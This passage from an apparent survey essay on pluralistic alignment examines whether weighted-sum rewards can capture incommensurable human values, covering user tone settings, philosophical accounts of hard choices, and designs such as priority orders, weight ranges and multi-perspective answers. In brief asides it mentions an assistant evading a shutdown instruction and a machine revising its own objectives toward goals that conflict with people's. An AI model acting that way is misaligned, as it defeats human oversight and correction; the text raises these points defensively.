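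Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that such proposals should not start from human preferences, even with the worst ones removed, because people reward agreement more reliably than correction. They would start with a fixed floor that requires a model to solve the user's actual problem as competently as it can while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. For example, it may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. Above that floor, they leave a wide range of tradeoffs open to people with different values.

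Companies and governments still influence their floor. Kazeev and Phan concede that users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for requesting a sales pitch, so developers have to decide how strictly to enforce honesty. They also discuss laws that require a model to leave out true information, and governments that require it to endorse official claims. In the second case, a developer has to break the rule of honesty or leave the market.

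Both schemes give most of the power to whoever controls the upper levels. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the limits set by a popular model provider bind every application built on its model. They also admit that they have no general principle for deciding which restriction belongs in which tier. Anyone with enough skill and computing power, they concede, can run an openly released model without the limits. As a remedy, Gârbacea proposes public deliberation about the bounds, outside audits and a right to contest what the system has learned.

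The relocation objection is strongest here, because users cannot override a bound with any weight they choose. But when a bound protects other people, giving users more control would be the wrong response. A car owner, for example, has good reason to want a say in the limit but none to want thieves to set it. Such limits should be judged by how the company or legislature decides on them and whether the people affected can challenge the decision.

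### What ChatGPT lets users change

ChatGPT gives its users direct control mainly over style. According to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, OpenAI announced settings on December 19, 2025 for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Each has three positions (more, less and default) rather than a numerical scale. A separate menu offers overall styles such as Professional, Candid and Quirky.

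OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes the settings as changing the manner of ChatGPT's replies but not its capabilities. In an OpenAI example, a user who has selected the Friendly style and asks for code to calculate shipping costs gets ordinary code, without friendly remarks. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends that users also describe themselves and their wishes in custom instructions and let ChatGPT keep memories of earlier chats. These controls can conflict. For example, a saved memory that a user prefers serious replies may override the style they picked from the menu.

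None of these controls exposes objective weights. Users cannot see how an answer scored for helpfulness or harmlessness, or specify how much of one they would give up for the other. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that the new settings probably work as an extension of custom instructions. If so, asking for more warmth adds a request to the prompt without telling the user which other quality might suffer. OpenAI's published Model Spec describes some of the company's choices about how its models should behave and which behaviours users may change, but it states them as written rules rather than weights.

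The four settings fall within the group that Gârbacea considers clearly appropriate to personalize, where a poor choice harms nobody else. OpenAI decides what "default" means, so if its next model is warmer than the last, users who chose the default will get warmer answers without changing the setting.

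## Whether a weighted sum can express plural values

A user asks a chatbot to draft a reply to a friend who has sent the manuscript of their first novel. Draft A is frank about the book's faults and rather cold. Draft B is warmer but leaves out most of the criticism. On invented scales from 0 to 1 for candour and kindness, A scores (0.8, 0.4) and B scores (0.5, 0.7). With a weight of 0.5 on each objective, both drafts total 0.6, so the linear rule treats them as equally good. The user can't choose between them either, but may not think they are equally good.

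### The small-improvement test

Suppose the chatbot replaces one evasive sentence in A, which makes the draft slightly franker and no less kind. The new version, A⁺, scores (0.81, 0.4). If A and B were equally good, A⁺ would have to be better than B. But the user may agree that A⁺ improves on A and still not find it better than B. In that case A and B are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

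The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of this test to the 1950s. The best-known example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, compares a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. Slightly improving the legal career would not make it the better choice, so the two careers are not equally good either.

Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies the test to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. Learning that he could contribute slightly more to the war would not have settled his choice. Wang argues that even if the student had known exactly what he would achieve in the war and how his mother would fare without him, he would still have had to work out how much each should count.

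A sense of loss is not enough to show that options are incommensurable. Someone who takes two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate and still clearly prefer the vanilla. Incommensurability also doesn't require high stakes. Wang finds a holiday in Lisbon incommensurable with one in Barcelona, though nobody would agonize over that choice as Sartre's student did over his.

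### Many values, one ranking

Having several values does not by itself make options incommensurable. Wang describes incommensurability as a relation between options, not between objectives. A shopper who cares about both apples and oranges may be exactly indifferent between a basket of three apples and four oranges and a basket of one apple and seven oranges. Adding one apple to either basket would then make the shopper prefer that basket.

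"Incommensurable" also has a weaker sense. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang uses it for things that have no shared unit of measurement, and uses "incomparable" for things that no comparison relates. Justice and mercy may have no shared unit, but a state's policy of proportionate punishment still does more for its political legitimacy than one traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket.

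A weight sets an exchange rate between units, so the lack of a unit already counts against reading the weights on objectives literally. Chang concludes that methods such as cost-benefit analysis can at best be crude guides to rational choice. A crude guide could still rank every pair of options correctly, but options like the two drafts have no correct ranking.

Writers on alignment often take their pluralism from Isaiah Berlin, who argued that basic values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, concludes that developers cannot solve this problem by finding better weights, because no correct weights exist. A system that moderates online content, for example, has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy, and any fixed formula will sacrifice something important in some cases.

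Spizzirri moves too quickly from Berlin's pluralism to the claim that no consistent ranking could represent human values. The shopper has two values and still ranks every option. To show that a weighted sum fails, a critic needs particular pairs of options that a reasonable person cannot rank. The small-improvement test identifies such pairs.

### Rival explanations of being torn

Philosophers disagree about what the test reveals. The table applies four accounts to the two drafts.

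| Account | How A and B compare | Is some w right for this user? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability (Raz) | No comparison holds between them | No |
| Parity (Chang) | They are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal | No |
| Vagueness (John Broome) | One of the usual three relations holds, but it is indeterminate which | None definitely |
| Ignorance (Paul Forrester) | One of the usual three relations holds, but nobody knows which | Yes, but nobody knows it |

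Chang argues for parity by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are so different that calling them equal seems wrong. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone Mozart clearly surpasses and is therefore comparable with. If one small step along the series cannot turn comparable artists into incomparable ones, Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo. Critics suspect that this argument has the same flaw as the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does.

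On the vagueness account, "better" is vague in the same way as "bald". Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle it. Broome goes further and argues that vagueness rules out incommensurability. His argument relies on the principle that if "x is better than y" is even slightly truer than "y is better than x", then x is better. Chang replies that this is plausible only for things measured in units, such as the weight of two objects on a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle, but also notes that the vagueness account has the advantage of simplicity, because everyone already accepts that many words are vague.

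### The argument against every setting

The case against the weighted sum has two premises:

1. At any setting, a weighted sum ranks one of two answers above the other or ranks them as equal.
2. Some reasonable people find some pairs of answers incommensurable.
3. Therefore, every setting misdescribes those people.

The first premise holds because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. With weight w on candour, A scores 0.4 + 0.4w and B scores 0.7 − 0.2w. A wins if w is above 0.5, and B wins if w is below 0.5. At 0.5 they tie, but A⁺ then scores 0.605 and beats B, so no value of w leaves the user undecided between B and both versions of A.

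A different formula would not help. The Chebyshev rule also gives each answer one number, so it too ranks every pair.

A trained model may give two answers almost equally often even when its reward ranks one above the other. If the reference model gives A⁺ and B equally often and β is 0.1, the exact solution gives A⁺ 51% of the time and B 49%. This split follows the ranking, though it could be mistaken for hesitation. If the chatbot raises A's candour to 0.9, the model gives the improved draft 62% of the time, even if the user is still torn. Wang adds that evenly spread probabilities cannot identify a hard choice, because they are just as consistent with equal options or uncertainty.

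Some supporters of adjustable tradeoffs acknowledge the conflict. In the roadmap that proposed trade-off steerable benchmarks, Sorensen and colleagues concede that these benchmarks are incompatible with incommensurable values, as is "most of machine learning". They concede something similar about benchmarks that combine the ratings of a jury of people. Yet the same roadmap cites Berlin among the thinkers who praised political pluralism, and one reason it gives for building pluralistic systems is that pluralism is itself valuable.

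The concession concerns the strong view that values cannot be traded off at all. Someone can be torn between A and B and still make many other tradeoffs easily. Suppose draft D is slightly franker than A but cruel, with scores of (0.81, 0.05). Almost anyone would choose A, giving up 0.01 of candour for 0.35 of kindness, and a weighted sum also favours A at nearly all weights. The argument shows that a weighted sum is wrong about some pairs, but not how many.

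### Why the Pareto front does not help

A developer might respond by leaving the scores uncombined and using the Pareto front, which ranks no undominated answer above another. This seems to suit someone who is torn between answers. In the revised version of the paper, presented at a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability, Wang argues that the front cannot identify incommensurable options either.

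In the example, A, B and D are all on the front because none dominates another. The user is torn between A and B but clearly prefers A to D, and the front doesn't show this difference. The front would also be the same if the user found A and B exactly equal. In Wang's more extreme example of a clear preference, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be Pareto-optimal, since each offers something the other lacks.

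Wang accepts that a front is useful for discarding bad options. In one study of liver transplants, researchers simulated hundreds of rules for deciding how far a donated organ should travel. Wider sharing gives the sickest patients access to more organs but increases transport time. The researchers plotted deaths, regional inequality and transport distance for each rule, discarded the dominated rules and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Wang objects that no later step in the optimization can identify which of the remaining choices are hard.

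Spizzirri also argues that methods with several objectives postpone ranking those objectives but don't avoid it. The system still has to produce one answer, which requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision. When a user sets the weights, that decision falls to the user, who may make it once for thousands of later answers.

### What goes wrong in alignment

Wang describes three alignment problems that follow when a system cannot identify hard choices.

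The "blockage problem" affects developers who want to build several values into a system. Suppose all experts in ethics agree that fairness and efficiency both matter and that no exact exchange rate between them is correct. A system with a fixed rate of 50:50 would then depart from what the experts believe, even though they agree with each other and are missing no facts. The problem doesn't arise under theories that rank everything, such as pure utilitarianism, but most developers don't want to commit to one.

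The "untrustworthiness problem" is that people may be wary of a machine that treats every choice as easy, just as they might have thought something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy. This is the weakest of the three problems because it rests on an intuition about character. Wang admits that people have long let ordinary software make choices for them without requiring it to recognize hard ones.

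In learning from preferences, the "unreliability problem" is that the same recorded choice can reflect different attitudes. Someone who chooses Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have started out torn and come to prefer it after reflection. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attributes the problem to the way developers generally collect comparisons, which requires raters to state a preference and gives them no way to answer "incomparable".

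Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show what such data leave out. They model a person as having several priorities and total the reasons for each option separately. With equal weights, the case for A is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, from its lead in candour, and the case for B is also 0.15, from its lead in kindness. For two nearly identical drafts that score (0.61, 0.59) and (0.60, 0.60), the case for each is only 0.005. The weighted sums are equal within each pair, but the person is conflicted about the first pair and indifferent about the second. Flanigan and Si compare conflict to choosing between saving one's mother and saving 1,000 strangers, and indifference to choosing whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag.

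Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to a special case of their model in which all indecision is noise. A vector reward preserves the information needed to tell conflict from indifference, which is lost when the scores are combined into one number. But a large, evenly balanced conflict is not always a case of incommensurability. The shopper with the two baskets, for example, has strong reasons on both sides and finds them exactly equal. To tell the cases apart, Flanigan and Si's model needs a threshold for how one-sided the reasons must be before a person can decide, and that threshold may differ between people.

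Developers could ask people to report when they are torn. Wang doubts that this would work on a large scale, because few respondents could reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. Simulations by Flanigan and Si offer some grounds for optimism, since letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when the answer did not distinguish conflict from indifference.

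### How far this reaches language models

Wang is cautious about extending the argument to language models. A self-driving car's planning software scores possible routes and takes the best one. A language model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona predicts text, which Wang regards as playing the part of a person who is choosing. The model has no wish of its own to see Gaudí's buildings or save money, and it can write that a choice is hard and explain why. An argument about optimizers may therefore not apply directly to what a chatbot writes.

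The reservation is a weaker defense of the methods that train chatbots. Wang points out that developers settle tradeoffs between objectives during training with a combined reward, which does rank every pair of answers. A model trained this way can still tell a user that two drafts are hard to choose between if its reward models score such replies highly. Whether it does so in the right cases is an empirical question.

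The evidence so far is discouraging, though none of it measures incommensurability directly. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked people and language models which of two patients should receive a kidney, and let them flip a coin instead. People chose the coin in nearly every kind of case, but the models rarely did. The team then trained four open models on the decisions of 132 people. The trained models chose the coin often, but more than 60% of those choices were in cases where the person had picked a patient. They also failed to choose the coin in over 75% of the cases where the person had chosen it.

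Respondents may choose a coin flip because the patients seem equally deserving, or because they don't want to be responsible for the result. The experiment therefore shows that the models were wrong about when people hesitate, but it doesn't show why they hesitate.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested a different kind of gap, where the stated preferences do not determine the answer. For example, if someone ranks four items from a to d, the ranking doesn't show whether they would rather have a and d together or b and c together. GPT-5.2 and three other models nearly always favoured the set with the top item, even when that set had only one item and the other had 20. They seldom stated that this was an assumption. On some tasks, adding a multiple-choice option for "not enough information" helped one model but led another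 to choose it even when the answer could be determined. The models only had to identify missing information, which is easier than recognizing that two fully described options are incommensurable.

### A setting as a decision

Defenders of adjustable weights can accept that no exchange rate between values already exists and say that the user creates one. A user who sets candour at 0.6 may be deciding what kind of friend to be. The setting then records a decision, as a signature on a contract does, so it does not misdescribe the user's values.

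Chang's work gives this reply some support. In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she describes someone choosing between a career in philosophy and one in commercial law. If the careers are on a par, the reasons the world supplies don't settle the choice, but the person can create a new reason to be a philosopher by committing to philosophy. On this view, the user who commits to candour makes the frank draft the better one for them, and a weight above 0.5 becomes accurate.

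The reply depends on the drafts being on a par. If they are incomparable, Chang thinks that reasons cannot guide the choice, and whoever selects one merely "plumps" for it. Other philosophers consider a choice justified as long as no alternative is better. By that lower standard, settings of 0.4 and 0.6 both produce a justifiable letter, even though both misdescribe a user who is torn.

Fixing the weights also prevents a series of swaps from ending in a worse draft. Someone torn between A and B might swap A for a slightly worse version of B, scoring (0.5, 0.68), and then swap that for a slightly worse version of A, scoring (0.78, 0.38). Each swap seems permissible, but the final draft is worse than the original on both objectives. At equal weights the three drafts total 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58, so neither swap would be allowed. Any other fixed weights would also prevent someone from ending up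 with the worse version of A.

Not every slider setting is a commitment, however. Chang contrasts committing to an option with drifting into the one of least resistance, which fairly describes leaving a default alone. Wang similarly separates resolving a hard choice, where deliberation changes what a person prefers, from picking an option arbitrarily. Someone who drags a slider to 0.6 may be doing either. Both philosophers think people can resolve hard choices in a way that current machines cannot, which is a reason to leave the decision to the user. Chang wants AI systems to recognize such choices and hand them back to people, but a slider set in advance settles later choices without presenting them to the user.

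### One setting, many letters

Treating the setting as a commitment is difficult mainly because users choose it without knowing every case it will govern. Sartre's student knew the one choice he faced, but a user who sets candour at 0.6 while thinking about the novel also sets it for a condolence letter, a job reference and a question about a medical result. If two condolence drafts score (0.8, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.7), the rule again selects the franker one, because it depends only on the scores. The user may not have meant to be that frank with someone who is grieving.

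A weighted sum with fixed weights can reproduce some judgments that seem to depend on context. In another of the kidney experiments, people usually put a patient's age ahead of their drinking habits, but might choose an older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had a serious illness. Dickerson and colleagues call such judgments context-sensitive. In a weighted sum, though, the older patient's two smaller advantages can add up to more than the younger patient's advantage in age.

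A fixed weight cannot represent changes in how much a point of candour is worth. Chang observes that two values do not compare the same way in every instance. Happiness may generally contribute more to a good life than the pleasure of food, but the best meal of a lifetime may contribute more than a birthday greeting from a distant acquaintance. Scores capture some of this variation, because that meal would score higher for pleasure than an ordinary dinner. They don't capture changes in what the same score is worth, such as when a point of candour matters to a different degree in a conversation about a novel than in one about a funeral.

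The user could choose new weights for every letter, but would then still have to make each hard choice. A network that predicts the weights from the prompt would save this effort, but the weights would be the network's predictions rather than the user's commitments. Separate weights for work, family and health are a reasonable compromise, as long as the choices within each group are similar.

Some priorities concern how answers relate to one another. Suppose a teacher uses the chatbot to comment on essays and wants it to be equally frank with every student. The right comment for one student then depends on what the others received, so no weights on the scores of a single comment can express the teacher's wish. Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable, and prove that comparisons of single answers cannot detect the most strongly inseparable ones.

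### If one draft is really better

A different reply denies that any options are incommensurable. On the ignorance account, the user is torn because they don't know which draft is better. If so, there is a correct w, any setting is an estimate of it, and being torn is a sign that the estimate is uncertain. Wang's point about perfect foresight does not refute this account, because the user may lack knowledge about value rather than about consequences. But the account gives the user little help in finding the correct w.

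*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) offers a formal reason to doubt that outcomes can be incomparable. Suppose two groups of people can each have a life of kind A or kind B, and that the kinds are incomparable. A⁺ is a slightly better version of A. A coin toss decides who gets what under two plans:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | First group A⁺, second group A | Both groups B |
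| Plan 2 | First group A, second group B | First group B, second group A |

Under either plan, each group has an even chance of each kind of life. Plan 1 is better for the first group, because its version of A is improved, and equally good for the second, so it seems better overall. But if the two kinds of life are incomparable enough that the small improvement doesn't make one better than the other, neither outcome of Plan 1 is better than either outcome of Plan 2, and it would be strange for a gamble to be better when none of its possible outcomes is.

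The paper concludes that anyone who believes in incomparable outcomes must reject either the principle that a plan is better if it is better for some people and worse for nobody, or the principle that a better gamble must have at least one better possible result. Both principles are attractive, so either is hard to give up. A defender of incomparability could reject the principle about gambles, arguing that Plan 1 is better because of each group's prospects and not because of any one result. The argument also concerns how good outcomes are for a whole population, so it is less relevant to whether one person can reasonably be torn between two letters.

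### A range of weights

The last reply is to keep the weighted sum but drop the assumption that a single setting has to represent the user. Suppose the user regards any weight on candour from 0.4 to 0.6 as reasonable, and one draft counts as better only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. B scores higher than A at 0.4 (0.62 to 0.56), and A scores higher than B at 0.6 (0.64 to 0.58), so the two are unranked. A⁺ and B are also unranked, as the small-improvement test requires. A still scores higher than D throughout the range, which matches the user's clear preference for A over D.

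Wang takes a similar idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a torn person to a jury whose members each have a complete ranking but disagree. Wang suggests building such a jury from several reward models with slightly different weights.

The range of reasonable weights has to be narrower than the range the control allows. If every weight from 0 to 1 counts as reasonable, A no longer beats D, because D wins once the weight on candour exceeds about 0.97. The choice between a frank letter and a cruel one would then count as a hard one, as it wrongly does under the Pareto front. Someone therefore has to decide which weights are reasonable, and the boundaries at 0.4 and 0.6 are as hard to justify exactly as a single weight would be. But an error at a boundary matters less,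 because it affects only the pairs whose ranking changes near it.

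## Acting without a single exchange rate

Developers can keep a vector reward's scores separate without asking anyone for one fixed set of objective weights. The table compares five ways to do this.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | A ranking of the objectives | One answer | Training for each ranking | The ranking, and when an objective is satisfied |
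| Agreement across a range | The lowest and highest reasonable weights | One answer, or a report that none is best | Several drafts and some questions to the user | The range |
| Refined options | Several versions of each option | An option that dominates, if one turns up | More drafts | The scores, and when to stop looking |
| Several answers | Only the question | A list of views | More to read | Which views are reasonable |
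| Inferred weights | Only the prompt | One answer | Training a small extra network | The data that the network learns from |

### A strict order of priorities

A lexicographic order ranks options by the first objective and uses the second only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then their second. If candour comes first and kindness second, no gain in kindness can make up for a loss of candour, so nobody has to set an exchange rate between them.

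The main problem with a strict order of objectives is its rigidity. If candour comes first, a cruel letter scoring 0.81 for candour and 0.05 for kindness beats one scoring 0.80 and 0.40, because a gain of 0.01 in candour outweighs any loss of kindness. Reward models return scores with many decimal places, so exact ties are rare and the second objective would hardly ever affect the ranking. When scores come in whole steps, a strict order is equivalent to a weighted sum that heavily favours the first objective. For two HelpSteer ratings, each from 0 to 4, weights of 5/6 and 1/6 produce the same ranking as a strict order, because one point on the first objective then outweighs four on the second.

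A strict order also does not allow for someone who is torn between two letters. Wang counts the philosopher John Rawls's ranked principles of justice among the few moral theories without hard choices.

The approach makes most sense when the lower-priority objective is worth little unless the higher-priority one is met. For example, brevity doesn't improve a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The approach also suits rules that nobody should trade away. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes that an instruction to shut down should take strict priority over an assistant's task, so that no amount of success at the task could justify evading the instruction.

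*SPA* (2025) puts harmlessness before helpfulness. It concludes that developers cannot maximize harmlessness before turning to helpfulness, so it approximates that strict order by training on pairs of answers.

### Specialists in order of priority

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, apply a priority order to mathematical reasoning. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the token probabilities of another, the teacher. In their first test, correct answers come first, then the quality of the reasoning, then conciseness. The method has four steps:

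1. Train specialists from the same starting model on different rewards. One specialist can serve several objectives.
2. Have the student, another copy of the starting model, write eight solutions to each problem.
3. Check each solution against the objectives in order. The specialist for the first objective that the solution fails becomes its teacher.
4. Train the student to bring its token probabilities on that solution closer to the teacher's.

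A solution with the wrong final answer fails the check for correctness. For a continuous score such as conciseness, a solution fails if it scores below the average of the eight. That rule would not work for correctness, because when all eight solutions are wrong, none scores below average, yet all need correcting. If a solution passes every check, the student stays essentially unchanged.

A conciseness specialist could still push the student away from correct reasoning. The method therefore compares the specialists' corrections at each token, where a correction lists the changes that would move the student's log-probabilities toward the specialist's. If the teacher's correction d points against a higher-priority correction c, meaning that their inner product ⟨d, c⟩ is negative, the method removes the opposing part:

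d′ = d − (⟨d, c⟩/‖c‖²) · c.

Suppose the next word could be "check", "guess" or "done", all equally likely. The correctness specialist's correction is c = (1, −1, 0) and the conciseness specialist's is d = (−1, 0, 1). Their inner product is −1, so d′ = (−0.5, −0.5, 1). The new correction still raises the student's probability of "done", but it no longer favours "guess" over "check".

The student and the specialists were versions of a model with about 30 billion parameters. The table shows how much of the best specialist's improvement over the starting model each combined model kept on three sets of competition problems. A negative figure means the combined model did worse than the starting model.

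| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | 103% | 103% | 47% |
| Rewarded soup, equal shares | 61% | 62% | 67% |
| Rewarded soup, double share for the reasoning specialist | 73% | 84% | 44% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | −458% | −154% | 356% |
| Weighted sum, 25 times the weight on correctness | −32% | −2% | 91% |
| Reasoning specialist alone | 100% | 100% | 39% |

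The weighted sums show why a developer might want a strict order of objectives. With equal weights, the average solution shrank from about 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. Giving correctness 25 times the weight of each of the other objectives brought accuracy back only to 70.0%.

But the new method's lead over the soups is smaller than it looks from the percentages. Its accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 73.5% for the better soup. The reasoning specialist alone made 39% of the possible gain in conciseness, so combining it with the conciseness specialist added little.

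A second test used five objectives and four specialists. The student kept 91% of the gain in accuracy and 89% of the gain in correct reasoning, while no competing method kept more than 57% of the first or 64% of the second. Without the step that removes opposing corrections, it kept 54% and 70%. The student became slightly worse than the starting model at verifying its work and avoiding dead ends, the third- and fourth-ranked objectives.

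Any strict order risks such losses, because a later specialist teaches only on solutions that pass every earlier check. If half of all solutions passed each check independently, the fifth objective would determine the teacher for one solution in 32. Jang and colleagues suggest minimum quotas or softer priorities, but a developer would then have to decide how much to risk on the higher-priority objectives.

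The method also still pursues trivial gains when a continuous objective ranks first. If that objective were harmlessness, the method would correct every answer that scored below the average of the eight, even if all eight were safe and their scores differed by only 0.001. A fixed minimum would avoid this, but the developer would have to set it. Users cannot change the order of objectives after training, so a different order requires another model.

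### Agreement across a range of weights

A user comparing the earlier drafts A and B, at (0.8, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.7), might regard any weight on candour from 0.4 to 0.6 as reasonable. One point of candour may then be worth anywhere from 0.67 to 1.5 points of kindness to that user.

Wang proposes a jury of reward models that score the same objectives but weight them differently. Each set of weights represents one ranking that Hájek and Rabinowicz would call permissible. The system picks an option that wins under every set of weights and treats options as equally good if they tie under every set. If different sets produce different winners, it treats the choice as hard.

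B's total score is 0.62 when the weight on candour is 0.4, and 0.58 when the weight is 0.6. The table shows what happens as the chatbot improves A.

| Draft A | Scores | Total at 0.4 | Total at 0.6 | Weight at which A and B tie | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.500 | Hard choice |
| Both scores up by 0.02 | (0.82, 0.42) | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.467 | Hard choice |
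| Both scores up by 0.1 | (0.90, 0.50) | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.333 | A wins |

A wins at every weight in the range only once both of its scores have risen by more than 0.06.

Robust optimization also works with a range of weights, but it assumes that one set is correct and that nobody knows which. A common version picks the option with the highest worst-case total. It would choose B over the original A, because B's total never falls below 0.58 and A's falls to 0.56. Wang's ensemble, by contrast, would rank neither draft above the other.

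Wang expects an ensemble to be slower and require more computation than a single reward model. With a vector reward, though, the extra computation is small, because the reward model scores each draft only once. Each draft's total is linear in w, so a draft that beats another at both ends of the range also beats it everywhere in between. Writing several drafts to compare takes more computation than scoring them.

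With three or more drafts, the developer also has to decide which ones to keep. Suppose draft C scores (0.63, 0.53). It beats A at a weight of 0.4 and B at 0.6, so neither beats it throughout the range, but it never has the highest total of the three. A rule that removes a draft only if the same other draft beats it throughout the range keeps C. A rule that keeps only drafts with the highest total at some weight drops it, even though a user torn between A and B might welcome a compromise.

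Once a system identifies a choice as hard, it can ask a person, pick at random, or revise its own objectives to settle the choice. Wang knows of no technique that lets a machine revise its objectives as people do, and warns that such a machine might come to pursue goals that conflict with ours. Picking at random seems fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. A self-driving car has no time to ask a person, but a chatbot usually does, and it can show the user a draft of each option.

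Wang has not tested the ensemble, and someone would have to set the range. If a developer narrowed it to between 0.45 and 0.55, A would win after an improvement of just over 0.03 on both scores, so the chatbot would ask less often. A user who is torn over a wider range would then get a confident answer even though the choice is hard for them.

### Letting people keep both options

A developer could instead estimate the range from people's choices, if people don't have to pick a single winner. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a person looks at a set of options and keeps every one they cannot rule out. The assistant then fits several utility functions (rules that score options) instead of one. In a simulation with two hidden utility functions, 100 such choices among 60 options were enough to recover both functions closely, up to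 changes of scale that don't affect the choices.

The paper also gives a safety reason for recording these answers. It studies an assistant that can act, do nothing or defer to the person. Deferring is always best if the person chooses rationally and the assistant is uncertain about what they want, but only sometimes best if the person makes mistakes. A person choosing between incomparable options may pick A one day and B the next, which looks like a mistake to an assistant that expects a complete ranking. The assistant then has less reason to defer, even though the person has made no error.

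Uncertainty about the person's utility also affects whether an assistant defers. In 1,000 simulations with noisy choices, an assistant that used only its best estimate of that utility never deferred. These are small numerical problems, so they do not show how well a chatbot could learn several utility functions from conversations.

### Looking for an option that dominates

Some choices are hard only because the options are too coarse. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. Any division seems to give one more at the other's expense, until they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

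The same can happen when one person's values conflict. Suppose "a frank letter" could mean either of two equally likely versions. Both score 0.8 for candour, but one scores 0.75 for kindness because it opens with what works in the novel, while the other is cruel and scores 0.05. Their average is draft A's score of (0.8, 0.4). Once the chatbot separates the two versions, the user can choose the first over B without assigning weights to candour and kindness, because it scores higher on both.

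London and Mohseni prove that refining an option in this way has a positive probability of revealing one that is best on every value, as long as the person's uncertainty allows for such an option. Their theorem does not establish how large that probability is. They contrast their approach with that of the philosopher Isaac Levi, who keeps the values fixed and considers every way of weighting them. When several options remain, Levi uses further values to choose among them.

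Refinement takes effort, so London and Mohseni also give a stopping rule. If each refinement takes the same effort and the expected gains shrink toward zero, a person should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the effort. A chatbot can write extra drafts with little effort, so it makes sense to try this before asking the user to choose. But more drafting can't resolve the conflict if A and B are already on the Pareto front of attainable letters, because no further draft can dominate either of them.

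### Several answers instead of one

When reasonable people disagree about a question, a chatbot can describe several of their views without needing weights from the user. Sorensen and colleagues' 2024 roadmap calls this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable at a given time.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train small models to answer this way without special instructions. They start from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations with machine-written perspectives that people have reviewed. They remove near-duplicates and add perspectives where needed, so that each situation has at least five. The model learns to list perspectives and then summarize them, and reinforcement learning rewards three things:

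1. Coverage, the share of the reference perspectives that the answer matches, earns up to 1.5 points.
2. Uniqueness, the share of the listed perspectives that are distinct, earns up to 0.3.
3. Following the required format earns up to 0.2.

Suppose a situation has five reference perspectives. An answer lists four perspectives, but two are near-duplicates and only three match a reference. Its coverage is 3/5 and its uniqueness is 3/4. Each listed perspective can match only one reference, so a single vague sentence cannot count as covering several references.

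The user doesn't set any weights, but this reward is a weighted sum that the researchers had to tune. When they removed the uniqueness reward, the answers kept getting longer during training and were more repetitive. When they gave uniqueness and coverage equal weight, the coverage score on situations with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

On test situations from ValuePrism, the collection it was trained on, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 47.2 for coverage. GPT-5.4, a much larger model from OpenAI, scored 39.2 when instructed to give several views. On a separate benchmark of social and political questions, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, 0.441 to 0.428. Some of the small model's lead on the first test may therefore come from learning what counts as a perspective in ValuePrism. Fu and colleagues warn that the collection may favour the values of majority groups, so a model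 can cover it well and still omit views that a minority considers reasonable.

Overton pluralism works best when someone wants to understand a disagreement. A user who has to send one letter can look at several drafts but must still choose one. Overton pluralism also does not protect other people, because a chatbot that gave all three answers to the car-theft question would give every user the full instructions.

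### Weights inferred from the prompt

*Preference Orchestrator* keeps the weighted sum but spares the user from setting it. Liu and colleagues train a small network on ordinary comparisons. They score the answer that raters preferred with every reward model, convert the scores into objective weights, and train the network to predict those weights from the prompt alone. The target weight for objective k is

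w_k = exp(r_k/τ) / [exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(r_M/τ)],

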